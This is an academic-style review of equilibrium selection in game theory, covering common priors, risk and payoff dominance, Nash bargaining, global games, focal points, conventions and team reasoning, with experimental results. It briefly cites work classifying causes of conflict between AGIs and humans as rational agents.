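Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, uses a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) to argue that the assumption leads to an absurd conclusion. The theorem states that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. People with a common prior could therefore never disagree openly, whatever private information they began with. Yet apparently rational people do so constantly. Hédoin mentions financial markets, where a buyer and a seller disagree about what an asset is worth and trade anyway,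 although each could learn something from the other's willingness to trade.

The theorem is compatible with the case of two confident players. Ann thinks Bob will demand 60 with probability 0.3, while Bob knows that he will. They can still share a prior, because neither knows what the other believes. The fact that actual people disagree openly has some force as an argument against common priors in general, but a defender of common priors can reply that they are not perfectly rational, and the dispute is about people who are.

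According to Hédoin, Morris also argued that most defences of the assumption are pragmatic. For example, some economists worry that without it they could explain any behaviour by picking suitable priors. Hédoin replies that they already let preferences differ from person to person, which is no less arbitrary. Pragmatic defences also concern what makes a model useful, not what a rational person must believe.

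In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul asks what the prior is supposed to be, and considers two answers. The prior may be only part of a notation for describing what players believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case they never held it at an earlier time, and Gul thinks that neither the assumption that priors agree nor the conclusion Aumann draws from it can be interpreted. If the players did hold the prior at an earlier time, Gul argues that it is hard to see why they must have agreed, or what it means for a player to have had probabilities for her own future choices.

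Aumann responded with another theorem, which Hédoin describes. If players with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they all update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new information, then they have a common prior. Aumann held that the earlier stage at which they share this prior can be hypothetical, like many of the situations that axiomatic theories use. Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the common prior assumption, so the theorem will not persuade anybody who doubts it. His objection looks right. Nobody in the exchange derives a common prior from rationality alone, and Hédoin suggests that when people do have one, it may come from belonging to the same community.

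Someone who suspects error could cite a result by Brandenburger and colleagues about players who take information at face value. Their example is a newspaper reader who never asks how the article would have read if events had gone differently, and so misses what she could have inferred from its wording. They prove that whatever choices players with different priors make, and whatever payoffs they expect, players with a common prior who make this kind of mistake could do the same. A difference in priors can therefore always be redescribed as a shared prior plus an error. But such errors can also be redescribed as a difference in priors, so we cannot tell from the players' choices which description is true.

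Asking the players about their beliefs would not help much either. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) considers what Ann believes, what she believes Bob believes, and so on up to any finite number of steps. It shows that in finite models, if the players' different priors rule out the same states of the world, players with a common prior could have exactly the same beliefs up to that step, so an interviewer who asked about only finitely many steps could not tell whether the players had a common prior.

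### Conflict in and out of equilibrium

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon's 1995 explanations for why they might still fight, listed in the first section, are commitment problems, private information and indivisibility.

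These explain why the states might be unable to find or keep an acceptable division, but not which of the many divisions between 30-70 and 70-30 they would choose. Even if both states know this range, can divide the territory freely and would keep any agreement, they could still make incompatible demands.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, include this possibility in a classification of the ways rational agents can end up in costly conflict. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), but the classification applies to any rational agents. They call a conflict costly if there is an outcome that everyone involved prefers to the one that occurred, and they separate conflicts in which the agents' strategies form an equilibrium from those in which they do not. A related poster, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient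 Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, lists the causes, which correspond to Fearon's as follows.

| Cause of conflict | Do the strategies form an equilibrium? | Fearon's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot make credible commitments | Yes | Commitment problems |
| Agents cannot or will not disclose private information | Yes | Private information and reasons to misrepresent it |
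| Miscoordination | No | None |

Fearon's third explanation, indivisibility, has no separate row because it can be treated as a commitment problem. Two sides could in principle hold a lottery for something they cannot divide, but they would have to commit to accepting the result. DiGiovanni and Clifton split miscoordination into pure coordination failures, where everyone prefers the same outcome, and bargaining problems such as Chicken.

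The classification explains why the demand game looks so unlike the standard cases. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Perfect measurement would remove that source of conflict, but the two sides could still expect different settlements.

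The dice players do not fit the table neatly. Their methods form an equilibrium, but the resulting demands may not. They have no private information about the payoffs. Nor do they face a commitment problem as DiGiovanni and Clifton define it, because that requires *every* equilibrium to be inefficient, and the demand game has efficient ones. It seems best to count their failure as a selection problem too, since their equilibrium wastes a fifth of the money and others would waste none.

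### More information about the facts

Nakajima (2026), in *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, studies a case in which players are uncertain about the facts as well as about each other, and sharing what they know helps only under some ways of playing. Two agents look for a target that is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each gets a clue that is right with probability 3/5 and then searches one place. Whoever finds the target wins a prize, which they split if both find it. The clues may come from independent sources or from a common source, in which case the second clue adds nothing to the first.

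Nakajima compares two symmetric equilibria, one with private clues and one with shared clues. Sharing makes discovery more likely if the probability of a common source is between about 0.54 and 1. But the game also has equilibria in which the agents ignore their clues and always search different places. They then find the target every time without sharing, and each wins half the time. An agent who abandoned this arrangement to follow her clue would expect 0.45 of the prize instead of 0.5. So whether sharing helps depends on which equilibria one compares, and Nakajima proves that it does not help in every comparison.

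This game isolates the difficulty well, although it involves search rather than bargaining and the agents share clues about the target rather than their plans. Suppose they share their clues and find that the clues conflict. Both now have the same information and consider the two places equally likely. If each tosses a coin, they will both search the wrong place a quarter of the time. They would be certain to find the target if each followed her own clue, or if each followed the other's. But the clues give them no reason to expect one arrangement over the other, and if only one agent switches to the other's clue, both search the same place.

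## Whether reason alone picks out one equilibrium

The older argument that rational players must reach an equilibrium depended on the assumption that some theory singles out one solution in every game. Several game theorists have tried to build such a theory using only the payoffs. Even if one of these theories selected a single equilibrium, it would help Ann and Bob only if each had reason to expect the other to follow it.

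### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff dominates another if every player gets more in it. Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, discusses a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. The equilibrium in which both choose Hi is payoff dominant, and Radzvilas reports that people choose Hi more than 90 per cent of the time in experiments. But common knowledge of rationality does not rule out Lo, because a player can still believe that the other will choose Hi with a probability below one third, and Lo is then the better choice.

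In the Stag Hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risky. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, uses these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter who believes the other will choose stag with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from hare. Stag is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so hare is better for most values of *p*.

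The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten captured this with the idea of risk dominance. In games with two players and two actions each, they take what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk dominates the other. A hunter who abandons a shared stag hunt loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who abandons a shared hare hunt loses 2 − 0 = 2. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hare risk dominates stag. In Clifton's Stag Hunt, where the threshold is exactly one half, the products are equal and neither equilibrium risk dominates.

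People do not reliably follow payoff dominance or risk dominance, even when both favour the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a two-player, two-action game in which one equilibrium met both criteria. Only half of the subjects chose its strategy. Ideal reasoners might do better, but the result makes it harder to treat the criteria as self-evident.

### The theory of Harsanyi and Selten

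Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, is the most complete attempt to solve the problem. According to van Damme, they required a theory to select exactly one combination of strategies in every game, and no player could have a reason to depart from that combination. The selection also had to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, and not on history, custom or anything else about the setting.

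Their procedure divides a game into independent parts where possible, deletes inferior strategies, and compares the remaining equilibria. For larger games, they define risk dominance by modelling how expectations might form.

1. Each hunter assumes that the other already knows whether the solution is stag or hare, and gives some probability *z* to its being stag.
2. Neither knows the other's *z*, so each treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since a hunter chooses stag only if her *z* is above two thirds, each initially expects stag from the other with probability one third.
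3. Against that expectation, stag is worth 4/3 and hare is worth 7/3, so both plan to hunt hare.
4. The procedure gradually replaces the initial expectations with the hunters' actual plans, and lets them revise as it goes. Hare is also the best response to hare, so neither revises, and the procedure ends there.

Even so, Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects stag in this game, because they ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They assumed that rational players can rely on one another to act on their common interest. Van Damme finds their arguments for this ranking not fully convincing. Maximising one's own expected payoff does not imply payoff dominance, and he quotes their admission that anyone who considers it essential to rationality has to build it into the definition.

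Harsanyi later changed his mind. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable. As van Damme explains, this theory picks the least risky equilibrium and does not compare payoffs between equilibria. In the Stag Hunt above, it selects hare. A hunter who follows the 1988 book, paired with one who follows the 1995 article, will therefore hunt stag alone and get nothing. Selten also proposed a new measure of risk dominance in 1995, for a restricted class of games, and in larger games it can disagree with the book's measure. If the two economists who knew the book's theory best departed from it, it is hard to believe that every ideal reasoner would deduce it.

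Every theory of this kind faces another difficulty if it must be consistent, meaning that if some players commit to their parts of a solution, the other players' parts are a solution of the smaller game that remains. Van Damme reports a proof by Henk Norde and colleagues (1996) that, for any equilibrium of a game, players can be added to make a larger game whose only equilibrium contains the original one. In the 40/50/60 game, for example, players can be added so that the only equilibrium contains the 60-40 split, and the theory must then select it. If the added players commit to their parts, Ann and Bob are left with the original game, and consistency makes 60-40 a solution of it. The same is true of 40-60 and 50-50, so a consistent theory cannot exclude any of them.

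Later papers reach similar conclusions from other axioms. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that every rule that keeps only some of the Nash equilibria violates at least one of the paper's axioms, and *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) contains axioms that rule out narrowing correlated equilibrium. Someone who believes reason selects one equilibrium can reject consistency, but must then explain why Ann and Bob should act differently in two situations where, given what everyone else is doing, their choices have the same consequences.

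### Nash's smoothing argument

Payoff dominance cannot rank the efficient splits in the demand game, since any change that benefits one player hurts the other, but risk dominance can. To compare 50-50 with 40-60, suppose Ann chooses between 40 and 50 while Bob chooses between 50 and 60. At 50-50, Ann would lose 10 by switching to 40 and Bob would lose 50 by switching to 60, so the product of their losses is 500. At 40-60, Ann would lose 40 by switching to 50 and Bob would lose 10 by switching to 50, so the product is 400. The even split has the larger product, so it risk dominates 40-60, and by the same calculation it risk dominates 60-40. Between any two efficient splits, risk dominance favours the one with the larger product of payoffs, here 2,500 against 2,400.

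Nash had arrived at the product of payoffs in a different way in 1953. In the demand game, players receive what they demand if their demands total 100, but nothing if they total 100.01. Nash smoothed this cutoff by supposing that demands slightly over the limit might still be compatible, with a probability that falls rapidly towards zero as the excess grows. He then asked which equilibria remain as the smoothing approaches zero.

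To see how this removes equilibria, suppose that Ann demands about 60 and Bob about 40, and that the chance of a deal depends only on the total. Asking for 1 more would raise what Ann gets from a deal by 1.7 per cent and what Bob gets by 2.5 per cent, but either increase would reduce the chance of a deal by the same proportion. If that proportion is 2 per cent, Bob should ask for more and Ann for less. Whatever the proportion is, at least one of them will want to change their demand unless the two demands are equal.

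The argument also covers players who value money differently. Each player maximises her own payoff multiplied by the chance of a deal. One equilibrium is the pair of demands that maximises the product of both players' payoffs and that chance. Bob's payoff is constant while his demand is fixed, so Ann cannot gain by changing hers, and the same is true of Bob. As the smoothing vanishes, this pair approaches the division with the largest product of payoffs.

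Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called this argument ingenious and mathematically sound but did not see why it was relevant, in a passage that Duman and Trockel quote. Their doubt is reasonable when information is complete, because Ann and Bob know that the edge is sharp. Duman and Trockel also show that a different smoothing selects a different split. Suppose that wherever Nash's smoothing gives excessive demands a 50 per cent chance, Ann's payoff reflects a 56 per cent chance and Bob's a 42 per cent chance, with similar adjustments elsewhere. The selected split is then 60-40. Every efficient split that leaves both players something is stable under exactly one such weighting. Nash's smoothing leads to an even split because it treats the players alike.

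Uncertainty about the other player's demand has a similar effect. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, let each player be slightly unsure what the other will demand, and then shrink that uncertainty to zero. Equally uncertain players split evenly. Otherwise, the less uncertain player gets the larger share. Andersson and colleagues do not claim to tell players what to believe. To use their result as advice, Ann would need to know how uncertain Bob was about her demand, and she has so far been unable to get that kind of knowledge by reasoning alone.

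### Slight doubts about the payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, put the noise in the players' observations of the payoffs. In an example from van Damme's survey, hunting stag together pays each hunter 4, and hunting it alone pays 0. Hare pays *x* to each hunter if both choose it and *x* + 1 to a hunter who chooses it alone. The Stag Hunt above is the case where *x* is 2. The hunters know only that *x* lies between −1 and 4, with all values equally likely, and each observes it with a small independent error.

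Whatever she expects the other to do, a hunter chooses stag if she observes a value clearly below 0 and hare if she observes one clearly above 3. A hunter who observes 0 thinks the other is as likely to have seen a lower value as a higher one, so she expects the other to choose stag with a probability of at least one half. At one half, stag is worth 2 and hare is worth 0.5, so she chooses stag. Once everyone knows this, the same reasoning applies to a hunter who observes slightly more than 0, and then to higher values. It stops where stag and hare are equally good for a hunter who expects stag with probability one half, which happens when 2 = *x* + 0.5, or *x* = 1.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 3 and also stops at 1.5. So when *x* is 2 and the noise is small, both hunt hare.

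Carlsson and van Damme's argument uses only the repeated deletion of strategies that no rational player would use. When the payoffs are common knowledge, this procedure deletes nothing in the Stag Hunt. When each player observes the payoffs with a little noise, it leaves one action for almost every observation. They prove that in games with two players and two actions each, it leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero.

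*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some players encourage higher actions by others. One combination of strategies still survives, but which one may depend on fine details of the noise.

Adding noise to payoffs can also select an equilibrium that is not risk dominant. Suppose three hunters get 1 each if all choose stag, but anyone who chooses stag gets nothing if fewer than three do. Hare always pays 0.35. In Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, each hunter initially expects each of the others to choose stag with probability 0.65, so the probability that both do is 0.42. This is above 0.35, so stag is risk dominant. With noisy payoffs, a hunter on the borderline between stag and hare thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will choose stag.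 The probability that both do is then one third, which is below 0.35, so she chooses hare.

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) raise a more basic objection by showing that the selection depends on the assumed noise, even in two-player, two-action games. In one of their examples, two players decide whether to attack. Staying back yields 0, while attacking yields 0.4 if both attack and gives −0.6 to a player who attacks alone. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability above 0.6, so staying back is risk dominant.

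Weinstein and Yildiz combine this game with a story by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. At first, the payoffs are equally likely to be as described or to make attacking worse than staying back, whatever the other player does. Player 1 learns which. If the payoffs are as described, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which sends a reply, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

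If player 1 learns that attacking is bad, she stays back. If player 2 receives no message, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that attacking is bad, so he stays back too. If player 1 sends a message and gets no reply, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it never arrived and that player 2 is staying back, so she does the same. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for about a hundred steps, yet neither attacks.

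Suppose instead that the other possibility at the start was that attacking benefits even a player who attacks alone. The same chain of reasoning then leads both players to attack, however many messages have arrived. What the players know about the payoffs can be the same in both cases to any finite number of steps, yet rational players must take opposite actions.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove more generally that for any rationalizable action, some slight change to a player's beliefs makes it her only rationalizable action. Their proof assumes that every action would be the best one under some possible payoffs, whatever the others did. All three demands are rationalizable in the 40/50/60 game, so there is a slight doubt under which Ann must demand 60, and another under which Bob must. Using doubt to select an equilibrium therefore requires choosing which doubt to introduce, and that is as hard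 as choosing the equilibrium directly.

A defender of risk dominance can reply that both versions of the message story start by giving the actual payoffs a probability of only one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, whose approach Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, count a story as close to the original game only if its prior gives the actual payoffs a probability near 1. By that standard, a nearby story selects staying back, but none selects attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz respond that players often have only their present beliefs, with no earlier stage from which to draw a prior. Kajii and Morris's standard favors risk dominance in this game, but only if the players have a common prior, which rationality does not guarantee.

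### Errors in a population

Other economists have dropped the assumption that players deduce the solution. In their models, members of large populations meet repeatedly, usually choose a best response to how others have been playing, and occasionally make mistakes. A run of mistakes can move a population from one convention to another. Over the long run, the population spends most of its time at conventions that only very unlikely mistakes can upset. Van Damme notes that with two players and two actions, such a convention is often the risk-dominant equilibrium, since its actions are best responses to a wider range of beliefs.

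In the demand game, the result depends on which mistakes people make. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, assume that people make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose by it, and find that the population settles on the division with the largest product of payoffs. When they also assume that people experiment only with demands that would benefit them if they caught on, the division becomes more equal. This assumption rules out mistakes by the side that would lose from a move from the equal convention to the largest-product one, and that move had relied partly on those mistakes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also mention a model by Peyton Young (1998) in which the population comes close to a third division, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The payoffs of a game do not determine how people err, so two strangers could not use these models to deduce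 a solution from the payoffs.

### Three ways to divide 100

Instead of modelling how players reach a division, one can list conditions that a reasonable division should meet. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this approach in 1950. He considered the pairs of payoffs that two players could agree on, together with what they get if they disagree, and in modern terms he used four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** no other feasible agreement is better for one player and no worse for the other.
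- **Symmetry:** if the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- **Scale invariance:** measuring one player's payoff in different units does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing agreements that the players would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

Only the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement satisfies all four of Nash's bargaining axioms. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, if new agreements let one player get more for any given payoff to the other, and the other's best possible payoff stays the same, the first player must not end up with less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of her largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution, which Kalai characterised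 in 1977, gives both players equal gains. It violates scale invariance but satisfies symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which neither player ends up with less whenever the set of possible agreements grows.

Independence and monotonicity both sound reasonable, but they conflict. If two players who value money linearly divide 100, all three solutions give 50-50. If player 2 may not receive more than 50, Nash's solution is still 50-50, because the cap removes only agreements that nobody would have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 66.7 to player 1 and 33.3 to player 2, because player 2's largest possible gain has halved. Rational people can disagree about whether losing that possibility should weaken player 2's claim.

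The solutions also diverge when the players value money differently. Suppose player 1's payoff is the amount *x* she receives, player 2's payoff is the square root of the remaining 100 − *x*, and both get zero if they disagree.

| Solution | What fixes *x* | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | *x*√(100 − *x*) is as large as possible | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
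| Egalitarian | *x* = √(100 − *x*) | 9.5 | 90.5 |

Nash's solution gives player 2 less because extra money adds proportionally less to his payoff, so he has less reason to risk the deal for it. The egalitarian figures look extreme because player 2's payoff can never exceed 10. Multiplying his payoff by ten would not change his preferences, but it would raise what the egalitarian solution gives player 1 from 9.5 to 61.8. The players can therefore use the egalitarian solution only if they agree on how to compare their payoffs.

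Suppose player 1 follows Nash and demands 66.7, while player 2 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and demands 38.2. The demands total 104.9, and both get nothing. If they swap theories, they demand 61.8 and 33.3 and leave 4.9 unclaimed. Each player has a motive to be convinced by the theory that gives her more, and the deal fails if both are. Even if neither is biased and each chooses between the two theories by an independent coin toss, the deal fails a quarter of the time.

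Players who agree on a bargaining solution may still differ over which outcome counts as disagreement. Suppose two players are dividing 100, both value money linearly, and player 1 can get 36 elsewhere. If she measures gains from that amount, maximizing the product of the players' gains gives her 68. van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives her only 60. If she demands 68 and player 2 follows their theory and demands 40, the demands total 108, exceeding the 100 available. Radzvilas points out that many games do not specify a single disagreement outcome. In a game like Chicken, each equilibrium could serve as the disagreement outcome, so players would have to solve a selection problem before they could apply the bargaining solution.

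### The symmetry argument

The even split may be the strongest candidate for a solution that players can deduce by reason alone. If Ann and Bob reason in the same way from identical positions, they will make the same demand. In the 40/50/60 game, they will then get 40 each, 50 each or no deal, and 50 each is the best of these. This conclusion holds even though Ann's choice does not cause Bob's, because 50 is also her best response if he demands 50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

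Symmetry alone does not single out the even split, since identical reasoners might also randomise in the same way. Besides the dice equilibrium from the previous section, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each player demands 40 with probability 2/3, 50 with probability 2/15 and 60 with probability 1/5. Players average 40 in both, so adding payoff dominance rules them out and leaves 50-50. Combining symmetry with payoff dominance seems reasonable, but it goes beyond rationality as economists define it, and Duman and Trockel argue that symmetry itself needs a justification, such as fairness.

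In some symmetric games, however, every efficient equilibrium treats the players differently. In the only symmetric equilibrium of Chicken, each driver swerves with probability 0.9, so they crash one time in a hundred. In the symmetric equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, each partner goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds. They spend the evening apart five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of two thirds. Either would get 1 by always going along with the other's favourite, but because they reason alike, they can't decide who should. They need something outside the payoffs to tell them apart, such as a custom of taking turns.

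Symmetry also does not settle the case where only one player values money by its square root, because identical reasoners in different positions need not make equal demands. They might still adopt the same theory, and exact copies who knew they were copies could perhaps rely on this, but most rational players are not copies of each other. Player 1 may find independence more convincing while player 2 prefers monotonicity, and neither has made an error of reasoning that the other could point out.

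## Focal points and conventions

Identical drivers in Chicken need something outside the payoffs to tell them apart. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often find it by looking for an outcome that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. He called such an outcome a focal point.

### What stands out

In one of Schelling's games, two people who cannot communicate each write down "heads" or "tails", and both succeed if they write the same word. The payoffs favour neither word, but Sugden reports in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that substantial majorities write "heads".

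Schelling thought that focal points also work when interests conflict. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, retell his example of two army commanders who each want to stop advancing without a battle. A river may be the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with the better land. The commander who does worse accepts the river because he expects the other to hold it. Likewise, if Bob is sure that Ann will demand 60, his best response is to demand 40, even if he thinks her reason is arbitrary.

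Schelling meant his account of focal points partly as advice. He argued that a theory of correct play should not require players to ignore details that could help them both. On Sugden's reading, a principle of correct play must serve each player's interests both given what the other will actually do and when the other follows the same principle. The first requirement allows the theory to use facts about how people behave, which Harsanyi and Selten had ruled out.

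### Precedent

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social convention on Schelling's idea. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes. To resume a conversation, one person had to call back while the other waited. It did not matter who did which, and by convention the original caller called back.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a population's behaviour by which people who repeatedly face a coordination problem reliably reach one of its equilibria. Each person conforms because she expects the others to, and her conforming gives them reason to expect her to conform again. Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience: an equilibrium stands out because people reached it last time.

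A precedent can fit more than one rule. A long record of original callers calling back also fits the rule "the original caller calls back until today, and the other person does so from tomorrow". Nobody in Oberlin would consider that rule because, Lewis argues, people find some analogies natural and ignore the rest, and they mostly find the same ones natural. He assumed that people tend to repeat what has worked unless they have a strong reason not to, and did not try to show that following precedent is rational. He also limited his theory to problems with little conflict of interest, so it does not directly cover the demand game.

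### Gilbert's objection

In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) asks whether perfect reasoners could use focal points. She imagines that a kidnapper has locked two strangers in separate cells. Each has a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button, and they go free only if they both press the same colour. Both hear a radio report about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food are red. Red now stands out for both, and this is common knowledge.

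Sally and Joe should each press red if the other will. If Sally tries to predict Joe's choice by reconstructing his reasoning, she finds that he is trying to predict hers. Both know that red stands out, but knowing this isn't the same as knowing that either of them will press it. Assigning probabilities to Joe's choices doesn't help, because Sally has no reason to think he is more likely to press red than blue unless she already believes that he tends to choose what stands out.

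Gilbert also imagines a broadcast announcing that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red would then stand out more than ever, but as the colour neither will press.

Gilbert accepts that people coordinate on what is salient. If people feel an instinctive pull towards the salient option and know that others feel it too, each has good reason to choose it. But she argues that this pull comes from human psychology, not rationality. Lewis had noted that nobody needs to feel the pull, as long as everybody believes that the others do. Gilbert finds this case disturbing because everyone would be wrong about everyone else, even though they would still coordinate.

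The objection looks logically right, but in Sally's case the missing belief can be very weak. She should press red if she thinks Joe even slightly more likely to press it than any other colour. Bargaining requires a stronger belief. Suppose Ann thinks an even split stands out, and so gives probability 0.4 to Bob demanding 50 and 0.3 each to 40 and 60. Demanding 50 is then worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 to her, and demanding 60 is worth 18, so she demands 40, which she is certain to get. She will demand 50 only if she gives probability 0.2 or less to Bob demanding 60.

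Schönherr (2021) argues in *Salience reasoning in coordination games* that reasoning from precedent can defeat itself. In his example, two friends who have always had lunch at McDonald's must choose separately between McDonald's and Wendy's. One of them can predict from the past that the other will go to McDonald's. But once she knows that he will choose by predicting her choice, only his prediction matters, and the precedent no longer directly supports her own prediction. Similarly, he argues, a chair's red appearance is no evidence of its colour once you learn that a red light is shining on it. He proposes that players use precedent while suspending judgement about what the other player expects.

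That is strange advice for perfect reasoners, because they would have to avoid drawing a conclusion they could draw. The precedent may still support her prediction indirectly, as evidence of what he expects her to do. But this assumes that he expects precedents to continue, and Gilbert says reason cannot establish that sort of fact about him.

### Redescribing the options, and reasoning as a team

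The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that players can solve the problem by describing their options differently. Sally and Joe could see themselves as choosing between the colour that stands out and a colour picked at random. If both press the one that stands out, they match for certain. If either picks at random, they match one time in four. Pressing the colour that stands out is never worse and may be better. The economist Michael Bacharach developed a theory in which the players' descriptions of their options are part of the game. On this view, a table of payoffs leaves out those descriptions, which affect what rational players can do. Someone who saw no difference between the buttons, for example, could only pick at random.

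Gilbert replies to Gauthier that Sally has reason to adopt the new description only if Joe does. The new description also omits an option they still have, which is to avoid the colour that stands out. If both avoid red and choose at random among the other three, they match one time in three, and neither can do better by switching alone. With this option restored, the game is a version of Hi-Lo, since there is also a better equilibrium in which both choose red and always match.

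Sugden and Bacharach proposed team reasoning as a solution to games like Hi-Lo. A team reasoner asks what the players should do together, rather than what she should do given the other player's likely choice. She finds the combination of actions that is best for them together and does her part. In Hi-Lo that means Hi, and for Sally and Joe it means red. The reasoning isn't circular because it doesn't start from a prediction of what the other player will do.

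Sally still gains from team reasoning only if Joe uses it too, so it adds an assumption to rationality as economists define it. Team reasoning is harder to sustain in bargaining. A team that cares only about the total is indifferent between a 60-40 and a 40-60 split and could let any cue decide, but the player who gets 40 has a motive to stop reasoning as a team member.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested when people use team reasoning. Their games had three equilibria. Two mirrored each other, so a team had no way to choose between them, and the third was the team's best choice. Players used team reasoning more readily when the third equilibrium's payoffs were more equal than the others', and less readily when it paid both players less than the others did.

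### Labels against payoffs

When interests coincide, people are good at finding focal points. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reported laboratory versions of Schelling's informal tests. A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, used games whose equilibria differ only in the labels on the strategies. Other researchers have since widely replicated and extended these results, according to Isoni and colleagues' survey.

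Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, showed how easily this success disappears. In one of their games, two players each chose between options called X and Y and earned money only if they matched. When a match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that matching on one option paid the first player $5 and the second slightly more, while matching on the other reversed these amounts.

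| Payoffs from a match | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

With a payoff difference of ten cents, players matched less often than if they had tossed coins. The difference hardly changed their incentives. A player should now choose her favourite option if she thinks the other will choose it with probability above 0.495, rather than 0.5. But players chose differently and could expect different choices from each other. In the ten-cent game, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose their own favourite.

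Crawford and colleagues suggest level-k thinking as an explanation. On this account, each player starts from a guess about instinctive choices and reasons only a step or two beyond it. Reasoning further would not help. If each player's first inclination is to favour herself, the next step is to give way, the one after is to insist again, and so on, so two players who stop at the same step always fail to coordinate.

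*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found that cues keep more of their effect when the game looks like bargaining. Two players saw a grid with valuable discs and a base for each player. They claimed discs separately, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each disc lay close to one player's base, which was a cue for each player to claim the nearer disc. The table gives the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the total available.

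| Values of the two discs | No disc closer to either base | One disc close to each base |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6 | 64.8 |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

Closeness greatly helped players coordinate when the discs had equal values, but hardly helped when one was worth ten times the other. Hiding the other player's values did not restore this benefit. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who knew only their own values claimed the near disc less often than players who knew all the values.

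Players might fail to coordinate because their payoffs are unequal or because they want different equilibria. The survey describes a "pizza night" game that separates these explanations. One player earns more than the other in both equilibria, but neither cares which equilibrium they reach. Players agreed more often in this game than in the Battle of the Sexes, though less often than with equal payoffs, so conflict of interest seems to cause most of the drop in agreement.

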